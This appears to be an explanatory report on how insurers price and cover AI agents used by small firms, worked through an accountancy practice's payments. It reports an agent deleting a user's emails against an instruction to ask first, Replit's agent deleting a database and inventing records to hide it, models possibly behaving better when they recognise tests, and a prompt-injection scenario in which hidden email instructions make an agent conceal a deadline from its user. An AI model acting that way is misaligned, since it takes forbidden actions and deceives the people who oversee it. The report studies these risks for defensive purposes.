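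If a partner approves the $40,000 payment without reading it, the wording could also produce an odd result. The payment is no longer an unapproved action, so the practice might find it harder to claim than if the agent had never asked the partner.

The practice can show the scope without a formal policy document. Summer Yue had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, so a saved copy of that instruction would be good evidence that it deleted her emails without the required approval. Someone who had given the agent full inbox access without such an instruction would have a weaker case, because the access suggests permission to delete. The practice should save its instructions, the agent's permissions and a record of approvals somewhere the agent can't change them.

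Cowbell evidently expects to cover some firms with poor safeguards. In its example claims, which Bacudo describes, one agent releases duplicate payments without human sign-off, another runs up charges because spending controls are weak, and a third files clients' tax returns at outdated rates without human review. Cowbell would be unlikely to advertise with these examples if it refused every firm that lacked such checks. The full policy could contain conditions that the examples leave out. A firm that states on its application that it reviews every return, but doesn't, could also lose its cover, as International Control Services did over MFA.

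### Armilla, Harbor and other specialists

Armilla sells AI liability cover as a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning that insurers in the Lloyd's of London market have authorised it to issue policies for them. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names it as one of five sellers of separate AI policies. The policies' limits range from $2 million to $50 million, and their premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The lowest premiums would suit a small firm, but the range doesn't show which seller offers them or what they cover. CSIS describes Armilla's products as "boutique". A small firm might be able to buy one through a specialist broker but is unlikely to come across one when renewing its ordinary insurance.

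Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that had raised $10 million by October 2026, wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If this works, the safeguard wouldn't depend on a partner remembering a rule, and Harbor would lose money when its monitoring failed. Harbor would also see the agents' actions directly, which an insurer can't do through an application form.

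Harbor would have to tell fraudulent payments from unusual but genuine ones, and a firm may switch off a monitor that blocks too many genuine payments. A fault in the monitor could also affect all of Harbor's customers at once. It is unclear whether a 15-person firm can buy the service, or whether it would work with an agent that runs inside another vendor's software.

Other sellers differ widely in how much they check. Underwriters at Beazley now ask about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. The start-up Klaimee sets its price after scanning public data about an agent, asking 30 questions and testing how the agent behaves. Testudo, which covers firms that use AI systems built by others, promised a policy without "invasive, time-consuming audits", as Big “I” reports. A busy small firm may well prefer Testudo's approach. Competition limited what cyber insurers could demand,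 and it could also limit what sellers of AI agent cover can demand.

### Do these products reward safeguards yet?

So far, the products sold to small firms mainly define which AI losses they cover. HSB's policy restores some of the coverage that general liability exclusions remove, but its public material does not link price or eligibility to any safeguard. Cowbell has a plausible way to measure safeguards but has not shown that a better score lowers the premium. Harbor's monitoring could improve safety directly if small firms can get it.

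Clearer definitions are still useful. A firm that knows its policy excludes AI can decide to deny its agent access to the bank account, and an insurer that knowingly covers agents has a reason to start asking about them. But no safeguard in HSB's or Cowbell's public material is certain to save a firm money.

Neither company has published sales or claims figures for these products, and Cowbell's policy can't have any claims before January 2027. The law firm CMS cites a finding that one in five insurance professionals knew of a client loss or claim from AI in the past year. That share isn't a claims frequency, because several respondents may have had the same client in mind and nobody counted the clients without a loss.

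Lawsuit counts are a poor substitute for data on insurance claims. Gallagher found that the number of AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. According to Insurance Journal, most AI litigation has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors. A small firm whose agent pays the wrong supplier may never sue anyone, so its loss would not appear in these figures.

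## Measuring the risk of an AI agent in a small firm

An insurer with no claims to study can still estimate a premium by splitting the expected loss into parts. For the accountancy practice's payments, the parts are the number of payments the agent prepares in a year (*N*), the chance that a payment contains a harmful error (*p*), the chance that someone catches the error in time (*d*), and the average cost if nobody does (*C*):

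Expected yearly loss = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*

In the earlier example, a partner's approval cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 6% to 2%. Those odds would fit an agent that prepares 6,000 payments a year, or about 24 per working day, and makes a harmful error in one of every 100,000. A partner who catches two thirds of the errors reduces the expected loss to 0.02 losses a year, or $2,000. If the insurer covers all of it and keeps 35% of the premium for expenses and profit, it must charge $2,000 / 0.65, or $3,077.

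| Harmful errors per 100,000 payments | Uncaught errors a year | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | $2,000 | $3,077 |
| 2 | 0.04 | $4,000 | $6,154 |
| 5 | 0.10 | $10,000 | $15,385 |
| 10 | 0.20 | $20,000 | $30,769 |

An agent that gets 99.99% of payments right would therefore cost ten times as much to insure as one that gets 99.999% right. The practice could hardly tell them apart by watching them work, because the worse agent would make a harmful error only about every 20 months and the better one about every 17 years. If the partner caught 80% of errors instead of two thirds, the expected loss would fall from $2,000 to $1,200.

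*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar formula. It multiplies severity, probability and usage, then adjusts for the agent's safeguards, the firm's industry and the risk of many losses at once. Both formulas simplify the risk. For example, an agent that has saved a fraudster's bank details may repeat the same wrong payment every week until somebody notices.

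### What an insurer knows about each part

The number of payments is the easiest part to measure, because the bank and the software vendor both record them. Insurers usually rely on turnover or headcount instead, measures that Trout and colleagues consider crude for AI agents. A firm's use of AI often jumps when it moves from a trial to everyday work, while its headcount stays the same.

Insurers can estimate the cost of an agent's errors partly from the cost of human mistakes. A $40,000 payment to the wrong supplier costs the same whether an employee or an agent prepared it. But the average cost of a human mistake may be too low an estimate for agents, since an agent can make many wrong payments before anyone checks.

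There is very little data on how often people catch an agent's errors. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask how often staff override the agent, but the answer is ambiguous. A partner who rejects one payment in 1,000 may have an excellent agent or may be approving payments without reading them. Planting false payments would be a better test. If the partner caught 20 out of 30, the true catch rate would probably be between about a half and four fifths, unless the partner knew about the test and took extra care.

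The error rate is the hardest part to measure because it is so low. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000, an insurer would need to see about 300,000 payments in a row without a harmful error. One practice would take 50 years to make that many. Fifty practices could supply the data in a year, but only if they all used the same agent in much the same way and noticed every error.

### Public records of AI incidents

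Public databases of AI incidents don't fill these gaps. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases from news reports and volunteers. According to Trout and colleagues, such databases rarely if ever give an incident's exact cost. They also can't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the tasks that went well.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) tried to get around this by comparing growth in incidents with growth in usage. AIUC produced the study by Trout and colleagues and also certifies and insures AI agents, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026). It indexed incidents and usage to 1 in 2023. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. The decline appeared in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two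 data sources.

This is only weak evidence that agents are becoming safer. The incident index includes lawsuits, account bans by AI companies and their reports of illegal images, none of which resembles a misdirected payment. Journalists may also lose interest in AI failures as these failures become routine. If the share of incidents that reached the news fell from 10% to 2%, reported incidents per use would drop by 80% even if agents were no safer.

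In the only comparison that took both figures from the same company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per message fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a company that gets better at finding misuse will report more of it. AIUC acknowledges that its data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

Small firms' errors are especially unlikely to appear in these databases. A firm that has sent a client's tax return to a stranger has good reason to keep quiet about it. It may also be unaware of the error, because an agent can seem to be working normally while producing plausible but wrong output.

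Insurers' own claims records would be a better source, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that histories of settled claims for AI agents do not exist yet.

### Tests of reliability

Insurers can use tests to learn about today's agents without waiting for accidents. The most relevant study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, such as finding information online and working with files. In the other benchmark, τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds.

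The researchers ran every task five times to see whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again. Their consistency score for a task is (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score is useful to an insurer because a firm can avoid giving an agent a task it always fails, but an agent that fails a task one time in five may look safe in a short trial.

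Consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The newest models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which is a concern for a practice whose agent prepares payments.

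These tests are far too small to measure the error rates that determine a premium. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because the others contained mistakes, so each model had 130 basic runs, five per task. Even a perfect score on 130 independent runs could not rule out a failure rate of 2.3%, which is 2,300 times the rate in the practice's example. Repeating one task five times gives less information than running five different tasks. An AI model judged the violations, and the researchers tried only one software set-up for each benchmark. A vendor's product might be safer because it has extra checks, or riskier because it has access to more tools.

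Tests are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting claims. If one agent issues wrong refunds in 10% of test cases and another in 1%, the second is very probably the better risk, but an insurer can't assume it will lead to one tenth as many claims. Estimating the difference in claims requires data on how test failures relate to real losses, which nobody can collect until there are enough claims.

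OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings. It also advises readers to consider evidence that the model can recognise tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at the practice.

### Tests with hidden instructions

Reliability tests like these leave out attackers, who can hide instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message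 about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, and the user receives a normal-looking summary.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for this kind of attack rather than a forecast of real attacks, because the competitors could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger. A criminal who emails an accountancy practice would usually have to guess both.

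Later results also show that hidden instructions are harder to resist than direct ones. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests of GPT-5.6, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against one version of the model. Hidden instructions succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average, depending on the version. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the competition because the attacks were different.

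The results also depend heavily on how a firm uses the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An insurer that asked only for the model's name could not distinguish between these levels of risk.

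To turn a success rate into an expected loss, the insurer also needs to know how many attacks a firm receives. Suppose the practice gets 20 emails a year with well-made hidden instructions. At a success rate of 0.5%, the agent would obey 0.1 of them a year, and at 3% it would obey 0.6. Both figures exceed the 0.06 ordinary payment errors in the example. If the practice gets one such email every ten years, the risk is negligible. Neither the competition nor OpenAI's tests show which email frequency is closer to the truth.

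### Why the data age quickly

Anything an insurer learns about an agent may be out of date before the policy ends. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. It published tests of Claude Opus 5 in July and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. If the practice's vendor always switched to the newest model, a policy that began in May would have covered at least four models by the autumn.

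METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its test tasks, which mostly involve software. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold during a one-year policy.

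Claims accumulate much more slowly. Suppose insurers receive one claim a year for every 100 agent policies, close to the rate for American cyber policies in NAIC's *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025). An insurer would need about 96 claims, or 9,600 policy-years, to estimate that rate to within 20%. With 2,000 policies, that would take nearly five years, enough time for 16 of METR's doublings. If measuring the effect of one safeguard required 14,700 policy-years in each group, as in the earlier example of a security control, the same insurer would need almost 15 years.

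METR's figure measures how long a software task an agent can complete, not how often it mishandles a payment, so it doesn't mean that error rates change tenfold in a year. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improves slowly. But a more capable agent is likely to get more work, which raises the expected loss unless the error rate falls enough to offset it.

Some data stay useful after a new model is released. A misdirected payment costs about the same whichever model prepared it, and partners' habits don't change with each release. An insurer could therefore keep using old claims to estimate costs and use new tests to estimate the error rate.

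Trout and colleagues offer a hopeful precedent from nuclear insurance. With very few accidents to learn from, insurers estimated that serious incidents occurred about once in 400 reactor-years, and a later study found this roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000. But nuclear insurers employed engineers to inspect each plant, and a $3,000 premium can't pay for similar inspections at a small firm.

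### Why the same agent is riskier in one firm than another

Suppose two practices rent the same agent, and each has it handle 6,000 payments a year, with an average of 0.06 errors. At the first practice, the bank blocks any payment over $10,000 and a partner catches two thirds of the errors, which leaves 0.02 errors a year and an expected annual loss of at most $200. At the second, the agent makes payments without review or a limit, and an error costs $100,000 on average, so the expected annual loss is $6,000. This is at least 30 times as much, although the model and its error rate are the same.

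Xu and colleagues simulated such differences for four kinds of customer, from a firm whose agent only reads data to one whose agent handles finances. A single price for everyone overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per monitored task and undercharged those whose agents handle finances by up to $55,000. The researchers set the losses by their own rules, so these figures only illustrate the problem. When they tested their risk score on 5,000 recorded coding sessions, it ranked a riskier session above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

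An insurer could read some of the differences between firms from an agent's settings and logs, but it would have to ask about others.

| Feature | What settings or logs can show | What the insurer must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which accounts the agent can open, and any payment limit | Whether staff share passwords with it |
| Connected tools | Which tools it has, and how often it uses them | Whether staff use other agents that the firm hasn't listed |
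| Instructions | The current text, and when it last changed | Which rules exist only in a partner's head |
| Staff habits | How quickly partners approve payments, and how many they reject | Whether they check new bank details by telephone |

The logs can reveal more than an application form. For example, they can show that a partner approves 24 payments in ten seconds every evening, which is too fast to read them. Settings also need interpretation, because an agent may not follow them. Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails despite an instruction to ask before acting.

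Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get this information from the companies that supply models and cloud computing. These companies can already see, for instance, which model version a customer uses and how often an agent takes important actions. This would avoid many weaknesses of forms and outside scans. But an AI company may see only the software vendor's account, not the practice behind it, and full logs would contain clients' tax records. Summary figures, such as the number of payments and the median approval time, would be easier to share.

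### When one fault strikes many firms

An insurer with accurate estimates for each firm still can't tell how much it could lose in total. Suppose it has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. The risks could be independent, or all the firms could depend on one supplier. In the second case, each firm has a 0.9% yearly risk of its own, plus a 0.1% yearly chance that a fault at the supplier strikes every firm at once.

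| | Independent risks | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 100 | About 100 |
| Claims in a typical year | 80 to 120 | 70 to 110 |
| A one-in-1,000 bad year | About 130 claims, or $13 million | 10,000 claims, or $1 billion |

If the insurer charges $1,538 per policy (the expected loss of $1,000 divided by 0.65), it collects $15.4 million a year. That would cover the losses in the bad year with independent risks, but the supplier's fault would cost 65 years of premiums. The insurer also couldn't see this danger in its own claims, because almost every year would look normal.

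Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*F* − *M*)²

Here *q* is the yearly chance of a shared fault, *F* is the average loss per policy in a year with the fault, and *M* is the average in other years. With *q* = 0.001, *F* = $100,000 and *M* = $900, the standard deviation is about $3,100 per policy, three times the expected loss. If the risks were independent, the standard deviation would be about $100 per policy for 10,000 policies and $10 for a million.

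A real fault would probably not affect every customer. For example, an update that made agents worse at spotting false bank details would cost a firm money only if a fraudster wrote to it and no partner noticed. But if 5% of the firms lost $100,000 each, the insurer would owe $50 million, more than three years of premiums.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Each company offers several models, and most software developers keep a second supplier in reserve, which limits the danger of simultaneous losses. Software vendors can also be a shared weakness. Researchers found a flaw that affected all agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data. Trout and colleagues judge the danger of simultaneous losses to be low or manageable for now, but expect this to change quickly.

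For now, insurers protect themselves with low coverage limits and exclusions for failures at AI suppliers. With such an exclusion, the practice would bear its own loss from a faulty update. The insurer also has to establish whether the supplier caused the loss.

### Working out who was at fault

Suppose a fraudster's email contains hidden instructions, the agent changes a supplier's bank details, and a partner approves the payment. The practice gave the agent access and approved the payment, the vendor's software didn't filter the email, and the AI company's model followed the hidden instructions. Rosanes writes that in such disputes the customer may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the customer set the agent up badly or gave it too much access.

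Perhaps no single party has the full record. The practice has a record of the approval, the vendor may have a log of the agent's actions, and the AI company knows which version of the model was running. The fraudster's instructions may have been on a web page that has since changed. The agent's own account isn't reliable evidence either. Trout and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a database and then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up.

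Investigators can't simply replay the incident. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, but repeated runs still differed, which they attribute to causes such as the load on the supplier's servers. If an investigator gives the model the fraudster's email 20 times and it obeys in ten of them, it clearly has a weakness. A run of 20 refusals is less informative, because a model that obeys 5% of the time would pass all 20 trials in 36% of cases. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version of the model before the investigation.

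The liability of a firm that uses AI is clearer than that of the company that supplies it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company that builds a medical chatbot on a foreign supplier's model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the company's liability is relatively clear, but the supplier's is unsettled. The practice would therefore probably have to compensate its client first and then try to recover the money from the vendor or the AI company.

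Xu and colleagues account for this problem in their loss formula by multiplying the expected payout by a measure of how clearly the records tie the loss to the agent. Suppose the practice has a 2% annual chance of a $100,000 loss and a $5,000 deductible. The insurer would expect to pay $1,900 a year if it could trace every loss to the agent, but only $1,140 if it could trace 60% of them and refused the rest. Poor records would make the policy cheaper to provide but much less useful to the practice.

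Trout and colleagues expect that few claims will be large enough to justify detailed tests of where a fault began. Insurers will therefore probably pay or refuse most claims from small firms without establishing a clear cause. They would learn what the error cost, but not whether a different model, a lower payment limit or a more attentive partner would have prevented it.

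## Safeguards insurers could require, and from whom

An insurer can require a safeguard without knowing why agents fail, as long as the safeguard limits the damage whatever the cause. For example, a bank can refuse any payment above $10,000, whether the agent misread an invoice or followed a fraudster's hidden instructions.

### Six safeguards for the accountancy practice

The table assumes that the American version of the practice makes 6,000 payments a year and that an hour of a partner's time costs $100. The costs are rough guesses.

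| Safeguard | Loss it addresses | Yearly cost | Proof that it is in place | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate login for the agent, with access only to what it needs | Leaked or altered records, and misuse by an attacker | $300 | A list of permissions from each system | Fair in ordinary security, indirect for agents |
| Payment caps at the bank | Large payments to the wrong account | $1,000 | The bank's record of the caps | No field studies, but the mechanism is certain |
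| A partner's approval of payments and other irreversible actions | Errors that nobody can undo | $3,000 for payments alone | Approval times, and a test with false payments | Weak, and dependent on attention |
| Tested backups | Deleted or overwritten records | $500 | A dated record of a test restore | Fair for ransomware, none for agents |
| Logs that the agent can't change | Repeated errors and disputed claims | $100 | One payment traced from email to bank | Almost none |
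| A way to stop the agent | Losses that grow while it runs | $100 | A timed drill | A few incidents |

If the agent used a partner's login, the records would not show which of them had changed a file, and the practice could not block the agent without also blocking the partner. The best evidence for limiting access comes from the tests that VentureBeat reported, in which the same model was far easier to attack when it operated a whole computer than when it worked in a restricted coding environment. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, so limited access may account for only part of the difference.

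A cap costs money because someone has to make the larger payments by hand. If 5% of payments exceed the cap and each takes two extra minutes, the extra work comes to ten hours a year. A cap on single payments doesn't stop ten wrong payments of $9,000, so the practice needs a daily limit as well.

Approval is the most expensive safeguard. At $100 an hour, $3,000 pays for 30 hours of a partner's time, or 18 seconds per payment. A partner can compare a name and an amount in that time but can't telephone a supplier. The practice might do better to call only about new suppliers and changed bank details. If these make up 2% of payments and each call takes five minutes, the calls cost $1,000 a year. They would catch most fake bank details but few misread invoices, so the practice would have to rely on the caps for those.

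Backups need some adjustment for agents. An agent can damage records gradually, so a practice that keeps backups for 30 days and notices the damage after 60 has no undamaged copy to restore. The agent's login also shouldn't be able to open the backups. Even with these changes, backups can't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent.

Logs don't prevent the first error. In its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, AIUC, the company that certifies and insures agents, recommends logging the agent's inputs, each tool it used, its permissions, any human approvals and the results. It treats the model's own account of its reasoning as an unverified explanation. Good logs can also increase the payouts the practice can expect, by $760 a year in the earlier example based on the loss formula by Xu and colleagues,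 if they allow every loss to be traced to the agent instead of only 60% of them.

Summer Yue could not stop her agent by sending it messages from her phone. The practice should be able to suspend the agent's login and freeze its bank access without relying on the agent to follow instructions. If a faulty agent makes a wrong $4,000 payment every ten minutes, stopping it in ten minutes instead of an hour reduces the loss from $24,000 to $4,000.

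An insurer that can spend at most $1,000 per policy on checking, as in the earlier example, should probably start with the caps, the permissions and the test restore. It can check all three using documents that the practice already has or can easily get. A test with false payments costs much more, and the insurer would have to repeat it because a partner's attention can lapse at any time.

### What the 92% figure counts

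Most of these safeguards are missing from cyber insurance forms. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that no standard cyber control would have helped in about 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she gains if insurers conclude that their existing questions are inadequate.

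The figure comes from 357 publicly reported incidents, dated roughly April 2025 to March 2026, which Kenneally collected from sources such as the AI Incident Database. She judged for each whether a standard control that firms adopt before a breach would have interrupted the harm or materially reduced it. She found no such control for 329 incidents (92%). For the other 28, she found that standard controls would have helped but not prevented the harm completely.

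Kenneally's explanation is sound. MFA shows who logged in, and software updates close known flaws, but neither can show whether an authorised agent made the right decision. A lawyer who files a citation that a chatbot invented has a problem even if nobody hacked the firm's systems. In an earlier position paper, *Artificial Insurance*, she argued more broadly that insurers' policies, controls and measurements fit AI badly across 15 categories of risk.

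But the 92% covers only incidents that reached public databases, and small firms' payment errors rarely do. This matters because the percentage depends on the mix of incidents. Suppose 90 of 100 incidents involve fabricated citations, biased decisions or fake videos, and ten involve agents with too much access. If tighter access would have helped in eight of those ten, an analyst would still report that standard controls were useless in 92% of incidents.

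The definition of a standard control also matters. Limited logins and tested backups are ordinary security measures that help when an agent goes wrong, but a list of controls that work before a breach could easily leave out backups. Kenneally also seems to have coded the incidents herself, and a second, independent coder might have put more than 28 in the group that security controls could have helped.

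An IBM study cited in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives almost the opposite impression. It found that 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. IBM counted breaches, where access controls are obviously relevant, while Kenneally counted public incidents of every kind. The 97% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other 87% of companies had access controls. An insurer covering agents should keep asking about security and also ask what the agent may do without approval.

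### The supplier's settings

The practice can use only the safeguards its suppliers have built. The software vendor decides whether the agent has its own login, whether the customer can export the logs and whether the agent can skip the approval step. It also chooses the model and may replace it without asking the practice. The bank decides whether a customer can set a separate cap for the agent, and the IT company runs the backups. The partners mostly control which jobs they give the agent and how carefully they check its work.

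They can't bargain for better settings either. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software developers disclaim all liability in standard contracts that consumers have little or no power to negotiate. A 15-person firm renting a standard product has little more bargaining power.

An insurer could therefore put pressure on vendors instead. Suppose 10,000 small firms rent their agents from 20 vendors. Checking every firm at $200 each would cost $2 million, while a far more thorough examination of every vendor, at $50,000 each, would cost $1 million. The insurer has three main ways to use the results.

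| Method | What it involves | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-product list | The insurer charges less for listed agents, or covers only those | The firm has to answer only one question | The list ages quickly and steers firms to the same products |
| Certification | The insurer accepts an outside body's certificate | The vendor pays for the testing | The firm may still set up the agent badly |
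| Default settings | The vendor sells the agent with caps and approval switched on | Uninsured firms benefit too | One insurer has little power over a vendor |

A list of products can go out of date quickly. Among At-Bay's customers, the riskiest brand of VPN changed within about a year. A list of agents could go out of date even if the product names stayed the same, because a vendor might switch the model behind its product.

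A popular list would also increase correlated losses by leading many of an insurer's customers to the same agent. Listing any product with certain features, such as a cap that the agent can't override, would be safer than naming a few favourites.

Default settings look the most promising for small firms because nobody at the firm has to do anything. In the made-up example at the start, insurers asked 100 of 1,000 practices for a payment cap and 60 set one. If a vendor serving 300 of the practices switched on a cap by default and half switched it off, 150 would still have it. The vendor might resist because customers complain when software blocks a genuine payment.

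One insurer can't do much about that. About 15% of small British firms have a specific cyber policy, so an insurer with a fifth of that market would insure about 3% of a vendor's customers. Large customers have more influence. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes how small AI vendors buy insurance to win contracts with large companies and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. The practice would benefit from this if its vendor sold everyone the same product with the same settings.

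### The AIUC-1 standard

All three writers have ties to AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist founded with Brandon Wang. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported AIUC's launch in July 2025. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is meant to pressure vendors through certification.

The July 2026 version has 51 active requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. For each requirement, AIUC lists measures a vendor should take and others it may take. The table shows how AIUC treats the six safeguards.

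| Safeguard | Treatment in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Separate and limited login | Limits on data and tools expected; a unique identity for each agent optional |
| Payment caps | Expected, along with limits on how often the agent acts |
| Human approval | Optional |
| Tested backups | No requirement |
| Logs | Basic logs expected; full records of each step and protection against tampering optional |
| A way to stop the agent | Optional, though AIUC suggests a "system freeze" in plans for handling failures |

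A certified vendor could therefore sell the practice an agent that makes payments without human approval and has no stop button. Making approval optional is reasonable for a standard that covers many kinds of agent, because a firm may not want to approve every answer from a customer service bot. But an insurer that accepted the certificate as proof of safeguards would still have to ask about approval and backups.

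#### How a vendor gets certified

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC first helps the vendor fix any gaps. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks, prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. An outside auditor examines the vendor's policies and controls. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. It repeats its tests every quarter, while the audit is yearly. BSI advertises this audit service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

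In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser identifies several weaknesses. AIUC doesn't define "AI agent" in the standard, so the vendor decides which product to certify and how much of it to include. The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Most seriously, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too generous.

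AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a good answer only if AIUC bears much of the loss itself. Suppose that certifying a weak vendor earns AIUC $50,000 and adds $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC bore all the claims, it would lose $150,000. If it passed 90% of them to other insurers, its share would be $20,000 and it would still make $30,000.

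There appears to be no independent evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses. The quarterly tests can't provide it, because confirming an error rate as low as the one in the practice's example would take about 300,000 payments without a mistake. Testing can still expose serious flaws, so a certificate is probably better than a vendor's unsupported promise. Better evidence would come from comparing losses per payment between customers of certified and uncertified vendors, adjusting for how each customer set up its agent.

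AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside certification. It also warns that a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the agent properly. A partner could still give a certified agent unlimited access to the firm's bank account. AIUC adds that relying on a few certifiers could spread the same false confidence to many firms.

Few 15-person firms could meet AIUC-1's 51 requirements themselves, so the practice would mostly see the standard as a badge on its vendor's website. Zeltser advises customers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. An insurer is better placed to do this than a partner at the practice, since it could ask the vendor once for all its policyholders.

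### Will insurers reward safeguards?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will do any of this well. They expect insurers to set AI premiums by crude measures, mainly a firm's size and industry, as they say most cyber insurers do. Insurers have little data on AI losses, and what they have soon goes out of date. Judging each firm's systems takes expertise that most insurers lack, and an insurer that paid for it would lose customers to cheaper and less demanding competitors. Crude pricing may keep the insurer solvent, but firms learn from it that safety won't make their insurance cheaper.

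*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers may not know which safeguards work and may prefer symbolic ones that help defend a lawsuit. It extends this argument to agents that transfer money incorrectly or place unwanted orders. Cowbell's published wording for its agent policy shows how this could happen, because a rule that nobody enforces might help a firm claim on the policy without making its agent safer. Schwarcz and Wolff do expect insurers to cope better with risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to produce good data.

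They write mainly about AI developers and whether liability would make them build safer models. An underwriter insuring a developer might have to judge whether a model could help someone create a biological weapon, whereas one insuring the practice mostly has to find out whether the bank has capped the agent's payments, which takes no knowledge of AI. But a small firm's premium leaves far less money for checking, so their argument about cost applies more strongly to small firms.

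The cyber record supports them on prices for small firms. Many small American firms paid flat rates, and Ning found that outside security scores had no meaningful effect on what small firms paid. But their claim about the whole market is too strong, because 39 of the 69 sets of pricing rules in the filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied took answers about security into account.

Schwarcz and Wolff also give too little weight to insurers' ability to refuse cover. In the British government's small survey, about two thirds of the insured firms had to meet security requirements to get their policy, and half of those spent at least £5,000 to comply. Insurers have also learned something about which controls work, since several now publish claims data on them. The cyber insurance record fits a small effect on safety better than no effect, though Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurance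 almost certainly won't make AI safer.

#### The case for insurance

Trout, Dattani and Kvist rely on older precedents. Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products, and in 1959 they set up an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout et al. link the institute's work to the 90% fall in American road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but much of that fall came before 1959, and better roads, medical care and seat belt laws also contributed.

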